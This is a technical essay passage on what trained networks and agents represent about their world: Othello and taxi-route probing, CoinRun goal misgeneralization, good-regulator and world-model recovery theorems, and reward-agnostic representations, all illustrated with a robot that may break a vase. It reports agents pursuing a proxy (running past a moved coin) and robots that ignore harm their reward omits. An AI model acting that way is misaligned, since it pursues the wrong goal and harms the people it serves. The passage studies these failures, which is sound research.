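In Othello, two players place discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip any opposing discs caught between their own. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained networks of the kind used in language models to continue lists of Othello moves. The training data contained only the names of the squares played, without the board or the rules.

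To find out whether a network represented the board anyway, the researchers used probes, small classifiers trained to read a particular fact from a network's internal activations. These probes classified each square as empty, black or white. The researchers also edited the activations so that a probe's output changed to a different disc on one square, and the network's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. This suggests that the network used the information rather than merely containing it.

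*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) applied a different test to two earlier networks, one trained on championship games and the other on random legal moves. It examined which continuations each network accepts as legal. Its "distinction" score takes pairs of different boards, finds the continuations that are legal on only one board of each pair, and measures how many of these the network accepts on that board and rejects on the other. Its "compression" score takes two move orders that lead to the same board and checks whether the network accepts the same continuations after both.

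| | Championship games | Random legal games |
|---|---|---|
| Games used for training | About 112,000 | 20 million |
| Top predictions that are illegal | 5.17% | 0.01% |
| Lowest error of a non-linear probe | 9.4% | 1.7% |
| Distinction (recall) | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| Compression (precision) | 0.00 | 0.98 |

The board was harder to read from the championship network, which also failed both later tests. This network confuses different boards, as an abstraction that merges states would, but it also treats identical boards as different when the moves came in another order. It still holds some information about the board, because the same kind of probe does worse on an untrained network, with an error rate of at least 25%.

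Neither network learned to win or received a reward, so their results don't show that learning to play well makes a network stop representing the board. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) contrasts the random-game network, which learns to predict legal moves, with AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that learns to play strategically. The championship network learned to predict the moves that experts made.

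Probes also have limits, since a probe may fail only because it tests for information in the wrong form. When Li and colleagues used simple linear probes to classify discs as black or white, the error never fell below 20%. In the later work on linear representations, the error fell below 10% when the probes instead classified discs by whether they belonged to the player about to move.

### Is it the kind of data or the amount?

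The random-game network trained on about 178 times as many games, which could explain its advantage. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on different amounts of the same data. With 20,000 games of each kind, a GPT-2 model without earlier language training predicted an illegal move 17.7% of the time on championship games and 26.8% on random ones. The other six models also made fewer illegal predictions on championship games. With the full datasets, the order reversed, and GPT-2's rates were 5.6% on championship games and less than 0.1% on random ones.

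The amount of training data matters a lot, at least for predicting legal moves. This isn't a direct test of what the networks have learned about the board, because Yuan and Søgaard tested each model on games of its own kind, and expert games may visit a narrower and more predictable range of positions.

Taxi routes provide evidence that the kind of data matters too. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* also trained networks to predict turn-by-turn directions in Manhattan. Some learned from the shortest routes between two places, some from routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths to imitate traffic, and some from random walks.

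| Training routes | Number of routes | Network parameters | Linear probe finds the current intersection | Distinction (recall) | Compression (precision) | Valid trips with 10% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 2.9 million | 89 million | 91% | 0.20 | 0.10 | 8% |
| Shortest with traffic | 31 million | 1.5 billion | 92% | 0.24 | 0.05 | 3% |
| Random walks | 91 million | 1.5 billion | 99% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 100% |

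All three networks produced valid routes at least 96% of the time when nobody interfered. In the detour test, the researchers replaced some of a network's chosen turns with other legal ones. The networks trained on purposeful routes then usually failed to reach the destination, even though a probe could identify their current intersection more than 90% of the time.

Going from 2.9 million to 31 million purposeful routes, with a much larger network, barely changed the distinction score. Training on random walks raised it to 1.00, with about three times as many routes as the larger purposeful set. The amounts of data differ, but the pattern suggests that a network learns less about its surroundings from purposeful behaviour because it seldom sees places away from good routes. He and colleagues similarly found that MuZero's model is least accurate for actions the agent rarely takes. The pattern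 also means that a successful probe isn't enough, because a network can hold information about where it is and still fail to use it when something unusual happens.

### Merging boards that allow the same moves

Even networks trained on millions of Othello games treat some different boards as the same. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) gave every board a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned a network on a small set of labelled games. They then compared the labels it predicted for other games. If the network represented games by their boards, two games that reached the same board should receive the same label, and games that reached different boards often should not. They repeated this with new random labels to calculate two scores between 0 and 1, one for treating identical boards alike and one for distinguishing different boards.

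A transformer trained to predict moves scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike, about the same as an untrained one (0.71). But it scored only 0.62 for telling different boards apart, against 0.84 for the untrained network. The score for telling boards apart also fell with training in the four other network designs tested. This drop is harder to interpret because the untrained versions often gave different labels to identical boards too, which raises their score for telling boards apart.

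The trained networks were more likely to treat two boards as the same if both allowed the same next moves. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to output the whole board, it often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with the correct set of legal moves, so it had recovered enough of the board for the task it was originally trained on.

Of these examples, this one shows most clearly how a training objective determines what a network merges, although the networks were trained to predict moves, not to earn reward. They also merged boards that have the same legal moves now but may allow different ones a few turns later. An exact bisimulation for move prediction would keep such boards apart.

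Merging made it harder for the networks to learn a new task. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned them to answer new questions about the board, such as which colour had more discs, and the networks that scored better on the two measures learned to do this better. A designer who corrects a reward faces a similar problem, because the new reward may depend on details that the old one did not require.

Researchers found a similar gap in physics. They trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits, and it predicted positions almost perfectly. But when they fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet, its predictions followed a different, nonsensical law of gravity for each sample of solar systems. The model had learned to predict orbits without organising its knowledge around the masses and distances that determine the force.

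### What CoinRun does and does not show

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels. The agent starts at the far left, avoids obstacles and collects a coin at the far right. The coin is the only source of reward.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the end, then moved the coin. The agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. The paper counted these cases separately from those where the agent died or got stuck, so the result is not just a loss of skill. Agents made the mistake less often if the coin had sometimes appeared in random places during training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading coins over the last 20% of the level in training was enough for the agent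 to collect coins placed anywhere.

In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps reached the moved coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent didn't seek out the coin and went on past it, but an agent that runs to the right will collect some coins by accident. The paper suggests that the small difference between the two agents may come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends.

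In this case, the training reward was correct. The agent received it for getting the coin, which is what the designers wanted. But the coin was always at the end of the level, so either one predicted the reward, as the smile and the word "happy" did in Armstrong's example. An agent could drop the coin from its representation without losing any reward in training.

The CoinRun experiment doesn't show whether the agent failed to represent the coin or represented it but attached no value to it. Either kind of agent would run past the coin, but they would differ in how easy they were to correct. Researchers could tell them apart by freezing the agent's internal features and retraining only the final layer on levels with the coin in random places. If the agent then went for the coin, its features must have included the coin's location. The original test is therefore evidence of what agents pursue,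 but only weak evidence of what they represent.

### Branwen and Turner on training to convergence

All these agents and networks stopped training at some point. Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, and Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, have disagreed about what would happen if training continued, and whether it matters. Their exchange followed a proposal for building an Othello player in two stages. A designer would train a network to predict legal moves until it represented the board well, then freeze those weights and add new layers that learn to play to win. The finished player would contain a good model of the board that people could inspect.

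Branwen expected this to fail in the limit. Players that reach perfect play all become value equivalent, and nothing in the reward makes them use parts of the board that don't affect the result. The new layers could ignore what the frozen ones provide. Branwen imagined a version of Othello with a button that wins the game on the first move. An optimal player would learn to press the button and nothing else. Chess endgame databases are a real example. They play perfectly, but nobody can find a model of chess in them, because whatever model helped to compute them was no longer needed afterwards.

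Turner asked for evidence that such results about convergence apply to realistic systems. Developers stop training large language models early because further training would be a poor use of computing power. Many different networks can also produce the same optimal policy, some using a model of the world and others using rules of thumb. Turner thinks the useful question is which of these networks training tends to produce from a given starting point.

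The vase example supports Turner here. The six-state robot and the three-block robot earn the same reward under R, so optimal behaviour alone doesn't favour either. Some other factor has to make a network stop representing the vase, such as limited capacity or a penalty on large weights like the one in MuZero's loss. But R also provides no incentive to keep representing the vase, or to learn to represent it in the first place.

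The Othello networks, which Branwen also cited, are weak evidence that the better player discarded much of its model of the board. The championship network started from random weights, so it never had a good model to discard, and it had far fewer games to learn from.

The two disagreed less about large models. Branwen accepted that, except on simple problems, most agents will not fully converge and will keep traces of what they knew before. Branwen also doubted that training a large pretrained language model to control a robot would ever remove most of its knowledge of the world. Such a model has spare capacity, and its earlier training favours keeping abilities that may be needed later. Designers can also prevent forgetting by rewarding the model for representing the world, for example with a reconstruction loss.

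Branwen's warning was about distillation, in which developers train a smaller or faster model to imitate a larger one. A model distilled to control a robot might never learn the parts of the larger model's knowledge that the task doesn't need. A designer who had studied the larger model, or had used its concept of a vase to write a safety rule, might find that the distilled model lacked that concept.

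### Pretrained and distilled models

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning changes only a small part of a pretrained language model's network, even under full fine-tuning, which leaves every parameter free to change. Pari, Shenfeld and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, set out to explain why a model forgets less with online reinforcement learning, in which it learns from outputs it generates during training.

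For large pretrained models, both findings favour Turner's reply and Branwen's concession. If most of the weights stay the same, the model probably still computes much of what it did before. A model that could represent vases before it was trained to deliver boxes is likely to be able to represent them afterwards.

However, a small change in the weights can greatly change how a model uses its knowledge. Suppose a network has an internal feature v that is 1 when the vase is intact and 0 when it is broken, and scores the short route as 1 + wv. With w = −5, the route scores −4 when the vase is intact and 1 when it is broken, as under R_H. If training on R moves w to 0, the robot takes the short route whether or not the vase is intact, even though the network still computes v. Only one weight has changed, so counting changed weights would greatly understate the change in behavior.

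This is a much better position than that of a robot with φ. A probe would still find the vase, and the owner could correct the robot by retraining a single weight. A robot trained from scratch on R may have no v to reconnect. Forgetting less on average doesn't guarantee that a particular feature survives, so a designer who depends on one would have to test for it.

The warning about distillation is based on argument, not measurement, but the vase example shows how the loss could happen. A parent model trained on R takes the short route whether the vase is intact or broken, and gives the route a value of 1 in both cases. A student that learns only from the parent's actions and values receives no information about the vase, however well the parent represents it. If the student also has to reproduce the parent's descriptions of each scene, its training includes information about the vase.

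The taxi networks offer some indirect support. They were trained on tens of millions of purposeful routes and learned little about the parts of the map that those routes avoided. A student that imitates a competent parent also sees mostly purposeful behaviour. Much would depend on whether the student is pretrained. A small controller trained from random weights can learn only what its parent's outputs contain. A pretrained model starts with other knowledge, and the evidence that fine-tuning changes only part of a network gives some reason to expect it to keep that knowledge.

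## What competence at many goals forces an agent to represent

A robot that only optimizes R can leave the vase out of its representation. An agent that takes many different instructions seems to need more, since it can't keep a vase intact on request without information about what breaks vases. Several theorems formalize this intuition, showing that an agent that does well at enough different goals must contain information about how its world works. Whether that information must cover the vase depends on which goals the agent has to do well at.

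### The good regulator theorem

The cyberneticists Conant and Ashby (1970) wrote in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* that any regulator that is "maximally both successful and simple" must be isomorphic to the system it regulates, meaning that the two share the same structure.

In their set-up, a system is in a random state. The regulator sees the state and chooses an output, and the state and output together determine an outcome. A successful regulator makes the entropy of the outcome as low as possible. Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are, and is zero when one outcome is certain.

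Suppose that in one system state the regulator sometimes picks an output that leads to outcome x and sometimes one that leads to y, and that x is at least as common overall as y. Always picking the first output would concentrate the outcomes further, so this regulator is not optimal. An optimal regulator can therefore randomise only between outputs with the same outcome. Conant and Ashby count this randomness as needless complexity. Without it, the regulator picks exactly one output in each system state, and they call this mapping from states to outputs a model.

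The mapping can be trivial. In the vase example, suppose the system state is whether the vase is intact, the output is the route, and the outcome is the number of steps to G. A robot that always takes the short route always arrives in one step, so the outcome has zero entropy, and the choice of route has no randomness to remove. By this definition the robot models the vase, although it takes the same route whether or not the vase is intact. A robot that always takes the long route does equally well, because low entropy requires the number of steps to be predictable, not small.

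### Storing information before the game is known

The first repair in Wentworth's (2021) *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* gives the regulator only partial data about the system and has it maximise expected utility instead of minimising entropy. Its best choice then depends only on the posterior, which is the probability of each system state given the data. If two observations lead to the same posterior, the same choice is best for both. The simplest optimal regulator therefore behaves as if it computed the posterior and discarded the observation. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) proves the same for regulators that minimise entropy, but points out that both results are about behaviour, so a regulator could produce the right outputs from a lookup table without computing a probability.

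To reach a conclusion about what is inside the regulator, Wentworth adds a memory. The regulator first receives data X and stores a summary M. Later it receives data Y, which determines the game it has to play, and it chooses its output from M and Y alone. The theorem needs four conditions:

1. The regulator makes optimal decisions.
2. The data arrive in at least two parts, so the regulator has to remember the first part.
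3. M contains as little information as optimal play allows.
4. The games are varied enough that, whenever two observations lead to different posteriors, the best play differs in at least one game.

M must then have exactly one value for each posterior. A regulator that gave two different posteriors the same value of M would play some game wrongly, and one that gave different values to two observations with the same posterior would store information it never needs.

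The vase example shows how much the fourth condition matters. Suppose the robot sees a blurred photograph and assigns probability p to the vase being intact. It can't look again, and its owner later announces a penalty c for breaking the vase. As before, the short route is better when p is below 0.1/c.

| Penalties the owner might announce | What the robot has to remember |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing about the vase |
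| 5 | Whether p is below 0.02 |
| 0.2 or 5 | Whether p is below 0.02, between 0.02 and 0.5, or above 0.5 |
| Any amount above 0.1 | The exact value of p |

Training on R corresponds to the first row. Adding a thousand more games that ignore the vase would still leave the robot with no memory of it. The third condition makes this worse, because a regulator that stores as little as possible must discard information about the vase if no game depends on it.

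M also doesn't have to look like a probability, because any set of distinct labels works, with one for each posterior. To learn what a label stands for, we would have to watch the robot play and note the penalty at which it changes route, which is 0.1/p.

### Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of switch to extract an entire transition function from an agent. The environment is a fully observed MDP without a reward or discount factor. It has finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, and every state can be reached from every other.

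That last condition rules out the vase example as it stands, because the robot can't leave G and a broken vase stays broken. To apply the theorem, we have to assume that after each trip somebody carries the robot back to A and sometimes replaces the vase. The proof relies on the agent repeating the same action many times from the same state, so it doesn't cover harm that nobody can undo.

A simple goal specifies a set of state-action pairs and when the agent must reach one of them: now, at the next step, or eventually. Simple goals can form a sequence, and the number of goals in the sequence is its depth. A goal can also combine several sequences with "or". In the researchers' example, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and raise the alarm.

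The agent receives a goal and the history so far, and chooses an action. It has failure rate δ up to depth n if, for every goal of at most that depth, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Theorem 1 concerns agents that do not choose at random. From such an agent's choices alone, one can compute an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

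For a transition with probability 0.5, a depth of 101 and a failure rate of 0.1, the error is at most √(0.5/90), or about 0.075. The same bound holds for an agent with a failure rate of 0.9 if it handles longer goals, with a depth of 901.

#### How either-or goals reveal a probability

Suppose the short route breaks an intact vase with probability 0.3, and we want to learn this number from the robot. We ask it to make ten trips down the short route, each past an intact vase. It succeeds if it begins with one action and at most r vases break, or if it begins with a different action and more than r break. The robot can't control how many vases break, so its first action is a bet on whether the number will exceed r.

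When r is 2, "at most 2" has a 38% chance and "more than 2" has 62%. When r is 3, "at most 3" has a 65% chance and "more than 3" has 35%. As we raise r from 0 to 10, a perfect agent switches from betting on "more than r" to betting on "at most r" at 3, and dividing 3 by the ten trips gives an estimate of 0.3. An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 may bet either way at 2 and at 3, so it could switch anywhere from 2 to 4, which gives an estimate from 0.2 to 0.4.

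This doesn't require inspecting the network's internals or observing the environment. The agent also doesn't have to be good at every goal of depth n, because the proof uses only these bets. Each bet narrows the range of probabilities consistent with the agent's choices, much as each added policy or function shrinks the class of value-equivalent models.

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the procedure on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on records of random behaviour, and longer records produced agents that could handle deeper goals. At every depth they tested, each agent failed some goals completely, so the theorem's condition didn't hold, but the average error of the recovered model was still low. The error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n was the greatest depth at which the agent's average shortfall stayed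 within 4%.

This is encouraging for agents that are good on average and bad in places. But the researchers averaged the error over all transitions, so the average could be low even if the model was wrong about a few of them.

### Agents with fewer goals

At depth 1 the bound divides by zero. Theorem 2 in the same paper shows that no proof could give a useful bound at this depth, because an agent can be optimal for every goal about the next state while its choices place no useful limit on any transition probability. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to reach the goal, but that can be the same action whether two actions' chances of reaching it are 0.2 and 0.1 or 0.9 and 0.8.

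An agent that plans far ahead for a single reward reveals more, but not much. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, ask how much somebody who knows nothing about an environment would learn from being told its optimal policy. For any reward that depends on the state and is not the same everywhere, the answer is exactly

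|S| × log₂ |A| bits

With 20 states and 5 actions, the policy contains about 46 bits. The environment's transition function has 20 × 5 × 19 = 1,900 free numbers, so the policy provides about one bit for every 41 of these numbers.

The proof is a counting argument. There are 5²⁰ policies that choose one fixed action in each state. Swapping the labels of actions turns any environment where one of these policies is optimal into an environment where another is optimal. So if all environments are equally likely at first, each policy is optimal in an equal share of them, and learning which policy is optimal rules out every environment outside its share.

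The formula doesn't specify which facts the 46 bits describe. In almost every environment drawn at random, each state has a single best action, and no two states are exactly alike. The environments people build are far more regular. In the vase example, always taking the short route is optimal under R whether or not it breaks the vase, so the policy contains no information about the breakage.

Agents with a limited set of skills fall between agents that pursue one reward and agents that can pursue every possible goal. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) studies robots that move blocks on a table. An intent describes the result an action is supposed to have, such as the block ending up in the gripper. A state affords the action if the real result comes close enough to the intended one. For example, a state affords picking up a block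 when the gripper is next to it, but not when the gripper is on the other side of the room.

They prove that an agent which achieves its general-purpose intents across a range of tasks must have a predictive model, but only of the states and actions where those intents succeed. They treat this limited coverage as an advantage. In their table-top tests, a partial model built from a language model left the search with fewer actions to consider and earned more reward than a full model. But nobody would include knocking a glass off the table among a robot's intended skills, so the theorem doesn't require the robot to model what happens when it does that.

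### Average performance and random choices

Theorem 1 assumes that an agent keeps to its failure rate on every single goal. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, assumes only a low average regret, where regret is the share of the best possible chance of success that the agent gives up. The agent may also choose at random. For a bet between an event and its opposite, let w be the probability that the agent picks the worse side, and let m be the distance between the better side's chance and one half. Then

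regret = w × 4m / (1 + 2m)

If the better side has a 90% chance, a regret of 0.05 means that the agent picks the wrong side less than 6% of the time. If the better side has a 51% chance, an agent that always picks the wrong side still has a regret of only 0.04. Close bets therefore reveal little, and Nayebi's proof sets aside those with a margin below some cut-off γ, which can be anything between 0 and 0.5. For n attempts at each action, the average error in the recovered transition probabilities satisfies

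average error ≤ t/√n + (average regret)/c + a term of order 1/n

where t = √((1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ)) and c = 4γ/(1 + 2γ). With γ = 0.25 and an average regret of 0.05, the middle term is 0.075 at any depth. Since c is always below 1, the bound can never fall below the average regret. In Theorem 1, by contrast, deeper goals drive the error towards zero.

The weaker assumption also leads to a weaker conclusion. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 transition probabilities, one for each combination of state, action and next state. If their average error is 0.01, 20 of them could be completely wrong, including the ones that describe a breaking vase.

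Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, keeps the requirement on every goal but allows random choices, as long as δ is below one half. Above that, the method fails, because an agent that tosses a coin between the two sides of every bet always achieves at least half the best chance. With k attempts, which make a goal of depth 2k + 1, the bound is

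|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P)L / k ) + 2L/(3k) + 1/k, where L = ln( 2(1 − δ) / (1 − 2δ) )

For the earlier case of P = 0.5, depth 101 and δ = 0.1, this gives about 0.12 instead of 0.075.

Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough for agents that don't randomise. The original bets combine a huge number of sequences, one for every possible order of successes and failures, whereas a bet between two streaks needs only two. Suppose a perfect agent would try for seven failures in a row over one success, but for one success over eight failures in a row. The probability of success must then lie between about 0.19 and 0.20. An agent's choices therefore reveal the probabilities in its world even if it is competent at far fewer goals than the original theorem assumed.

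### When the agent can't see the state

Cifuentes extends the recovery theorem to agents that receive only partial observations, but the extension reveals little about perception. The goals still refer to the true states, and the agent can satisfy them without knowing that it has. Under the optimal policy in the proof, the agent makes its first bet and then wanders at random until it has made enough attempts, so it could follow the policy without observing anything. It only has to judge correctly which side of the bet is more likely. The proof also depends on there being no time pressure, and Cifuentes warns that the result may fail if goals lose value with time.

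If the goals refer to observations instead, an agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying world. In the extreme case where every state looks the same, it needs no knowledge of that world at all. A robot whose owner asks for pictures of an intact vase may learn how to produce such pictures without learning whether the vase is intact.

Nayebi works with observations from the start. A test consists of a series of actions and an event that may follow, such as the camera showing an intact vase. The agent bets on whether the event will occur, using only what it has in memory. Suppose two histories end with the same view of a wall at G, but the vase survived in one and broke in the other. The test is to go back and look at the vase, and the chance of seeing it intact is 95% after the first history and 5% after the second. If the memory merges the two histories, the agent has to bet the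 same way in both, so it will be wrong in one of them. Nayebi's bound for such cases is

average regret ≥ q × c/2

where q is the probability that a randomly drawn pair of histories and a randomly drawn test expose a merger of this kind. Here γ is 0.45, so c/2 is about 0.47. If every test is about the vase, a robot that has forgotten it has a regret of at least 0.47, which nobody could miss. If one test in a thousand is about the vase, the minimum is 0.00047. The robot could then ignore the vase and still come within a twentieth of a percent of the best possible performance.

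Even perfect betting may not reveal the probabilities. Suppose an agent bets on a hidden coin that was tossed before it arrived. The coin lands heads 60% of the time in one world and 90% in another, so the best bet is heads in both. Nayebi solves this by letting the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and no regret, the typical error is at most 0.05, compared with 0.5 for a single lottery at even odds.

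Nayebi also shows that two agents with vanishing regret must sort histories in the same way, up to a change of labels, if neither stores distinctions that the tests don't require. This result holds for agents that face the same tests, so it doesn't guarantee that capable agents will share our categories. Two such agents would both leave out a vase that no test involves.

### Does the vase count as a state?

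All these theorems start from a given list of states or observations. If the list includes the condition of the vase, we can ask the three-block robot at A to take the short route when the vase is broken and the long route when it is intact. The robot makes the same choice in both cases, so it fails completely in one of them. Its failure rate is therefore 1, and Theorem 1 does not apply. If the list includes only locations, the same robot can be perfect at every goal we can state, in which case the theorem guarantees that it has an accurate model of how it moves between locations.

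The mathematics gives no reason to prefer either list. Nayebi accepts this limit, writing that no such theorem can make an agent draw distinctions "never tested by the goals". A company that found its robot competent at thousands of deliveries could infer that the robot knows its way around, but not whether it keeps track of what it breaks.

If an agent does pass tests involving the vase, the theorems considerably weaken the case against merging. An agent that can already deliver a box and leave the vase intact on request needs no new abstraction. Its owner can make that request without retraining the robot, though someone has to think of the vase first.

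The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. For a transition with probability 0.01, a depth of 101 and a failure rate of 0.1, the bound in Theorem 1 is about 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself, so the agent could treat the event as impossible. Reducing the bound to a tenth of the probability would require goals of depth 22,001. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that any agent with a limited horizon or a nonzero failure rate may not learn some unlikely transitions. The bound depends on how likely a transition is, regardless of how much people care about it.

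Some judgements about harm also require more than exact transition probabilities. In one house, a passing lorry shakes the vase off its stand half the time, whichever route the robot takes. In another, a cat sits on one of the two routes, chosen at random each day, and knocks the vase over if the robot meets it. In both houses, the vase breaks with probability one half on either route. But when it breaks, the other route would have saved it only in the second house. Nayebi proves that transition probabilities can't settle whether a different action would have prevented the harm in cases like these.

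Information in a policy can also go unused. Richens and colleagues say their theorem shows that the policy contains a world model, not that the agent plans with it. The theorem applies only while the agent remains competent at the goals. If a developer trains a general agent further on R alone, the agent may stop responding to requests about the vase without losing any reward. If it does, the theorem no longer guarantees anything, although Richens and colleagues note that probing the network can succeed where their method fails.

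Extracting the model is also difficult, because each transition probability needs its own series of bets. The 20-state environment has 2,000 such probabilities. A world described by twenty yes-or-no facts has about a million states and, with five actions, some 5.5 trillion transition probabilities, too many to ask an agent about. But someone who already suspects that the short route endangers the vase could ask about that one transition with about a hundred bets.

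## Abstractions built for a set of rewards

A designer who expects the reward to change can build the abstraction for several rewards. The abstraction then keeps every distinction that any of those rewards needs. How much this protects depends on which rewards are in the set and how they are written down.

### Bisimulation for several rewards

The definition of bisimulation needs only a small change. Given rewards R₁ to R_n, two states s and t in the same block must satisfy, for every action a:

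R_i(s, a) = R_i(t, a) for every reward i

The condition on transitions stays the same, and the multi-reward bisimulation is the coarsest grouping that meets both conditions. Partition refinement finds it as before, except that the first comparison uses a list of rewards instead of one. The blocks support every reward in the set and every weighted sum of them, so the owner can change the weights later without a new abstraction.

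In the vase example, suppose the set contains R and a second reward that is −5 for the action that breaks the vase and 0 otherwise. The second reward separates only the two A states, so the resulting abstraction has four blocks, as it does under R_H.

The owner could express the same concern as a penalty of 0.5 for every step that ends with the vase broken. With a discount factor of 0.9, the penalties for a vase that breaks now add up to 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5. The robot's choices don't change. The long route is still better by 4.9 if the vase is intact, and the short route is still better by 0.1 if it is broken. But at every location the penalty depends on whether the vase is broken, so partition refinement now keeps all six states separate.

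These two descriptions of one preference lead to the same behaviour but different abstractions. The six-block version can express any reward in this small world, including one for an intact vase at the end of the day, which the four-block version can't express. A designer who wants to keep the option of using other rewards therefore has a reason to describe values as conditions of the world rather than as penalties for events, although this requires more blocks.

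Keeping the rewards separate also matters. Suppose one person in the house would subtract 5 if the vase broke, and another, who hates the vase, would add 5. The two rewards sum to zero, so a bisimulation for R plus that sum leaves out the vase. A bisimulation for the full set keeps it, so the robot can still do the right thing once the two people settle their disagreement.

### Successor features

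Partition refinement needs a list of states. Successor features bring a similar idea to larger problems by describing each situation with d numbers, f(s, a), called features. For a policy π, the successor features are the expected discounted total of each feature:

ψ^π(s, a) = the expected value of f(s₀, a₀) + γ f(s₁, a₁) + γ² f(s₂, a₂) + …, starting with s₀ = s and a₀ = a

If a new reward is a weighted sum of the features, R = w · f, then

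Q^π(s, a) = w · ψ^π(s, a)

The agent learns ψ once and can then use d multiplications to evaluate the policy under any reward in the span of the features. To choose an action, the agent can evaluate several stored policies and take the action with the highest estimated value under any of them. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) calls this step generalised policy improvement. With universal successor features, the agent trains a policy for every weight vector, so it has an optimal policy for each reward in the span. *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (2022) points out that the exact guarantee covers only a d-dimensional family of rewards.

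For the vase robot, take one feature for entering G and one for breaking the vase:

| First action at A | Successor features, vase intact | Successor features, vase broken |
|---|---|---|
| Short | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Long | (0.9, 0) | (0.9, 0) |

The weights (1, 0) give R, and the weights (1, −5) give R_H. Under the second pair, the short route past an intact vase is worth 1 − 5 = −4 and the long route is worth 0.9, so the robot takes the long route without any further training.

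Without the breakage feature, every reward in the span is a multiple of R. When the owner supplies R_H, the usual procedure finds the closest multiple by least squares. Suppose the data contain each of the 12 state-action pairs equally often. Six of them enter G, of which five earn 1 and one earns −4, so the best multiple is their average, 1/6. Multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change which action is best, so the robot goes on breaking vases. With a penalty of 7, the multiple would be −1/6. The robot would then try to delay reaching the goal, and would take the long route even when the vase was already broken.

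This robot's policy may receive the whole state as input, including the vase. It still can't respond to the vase, because no weight on the one remaining feature makes the vase matter.

### Forward-backward representations

Picking features by hand requires some idea of the rewards to come. Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, proposed learning them from the dynamics. Their method trains two functions, a forward one F(s, a, z) and a backward one B(s, a), each of which outputs d numbers. The vector z stands for a task, and each z has its own policy π_z. Training uses observed transitions and no rewards, and aims for

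F(s₀, a₀, z) · B(s, a) ≈ M(s, a) / ρ(s, a)

Here M(s, a) is the expected discounted number of times the agent will take action a in state s if it starts with s₀ and a₀ and then follows π_z. ρ(s, a) is the share of the training data that this pair makes up. When a reward r arrives, the agent computes

z = the average of r(s, a) B(s, a) over the data

and then takes whichever action has the highest F(s, a, z) · z.

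A Q-value is the sum, over all state-action pairs, of expected visits times reward. If we replace the visits with F · B, we can take F out of the sum, which leaves F · z. So F · z is the Q-value of π_z. Since π_z always picks the action that maximises its own Q-value, it is optimal.

With a perfect F and B, this holds for any bounded reward. If the average error in F · B is at most ε, Touati and Ollivier prove that

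loss ≤ 3ε × (largest reward, ignoring its sign) / (1 − γ)

This bound also applies to R_H, unlike the bounds for approximate homomorphisms and value-equivalent models. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the bound is 1.2. Breaking an intact vase reduces value by 4.9, so a robot this accurate would have to go around it.

Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) prove in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* that an exact representation needs a dimension d of at least |S| × |A|, which is 12 for the vase example and infinite if states are continuous. With any smaller d, the predicted optimal values for some rewards are wrong by an arbitrarily large amount. Touati and Ollivier acknowledge that a d-dimensional z must lose information, and that the agent treats any reward uncorrelated with B as zero.

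The loss can also be partial. Suppose B gives the same vector to the short route past an intact vase and the short route past a broken one. The two rewards then enter z only through their average, 1 − 5p, where p is the share of intact vases. The three-block robot had to use the same average, and the consequence is the same when intact vases are rare. Touati and Ollivier observed this general kind of blurring in their experiments, where long-range behaviour was preserved but rewards were spread over nearby states.

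Designers may also narrow B deliberately. Preparing for every reward takes a large d and long exploration, so Touati and Ollivier suggest training B on only the part of the state that future rewards will depend on. For the game Ms. Pac-Man they used the player's position, which allows any reward based on position and no others. If a robot's B took only the robot's location as input, the robot would be as limited as one that used φ, but a person would have chosen that limit before any reward existed.

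Zheng and colleagues identify a second problem. F and the policies depend on each other, so training may not converge. Their simpler version learns F and B for one fixed policy, the one that collected the data, and then improves on that policy once. In small tests its errors were 100,000 times smaller, and across ten control domains it averaged 24% better performance on rewards it had not trained on. The drawback is that the agent can improve on the original policy by only a single step.

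### What behaviour models do with a new reward

Behavioural foundation models apply these methods at scale. Such a model trains in one environment without rewards, then acts on a new reward with no further learning or planning. *BFM-Zero* (2025) uses forward-backward representations to control a humanoid robot. A user can prompt it with a reward or a movement to copy.

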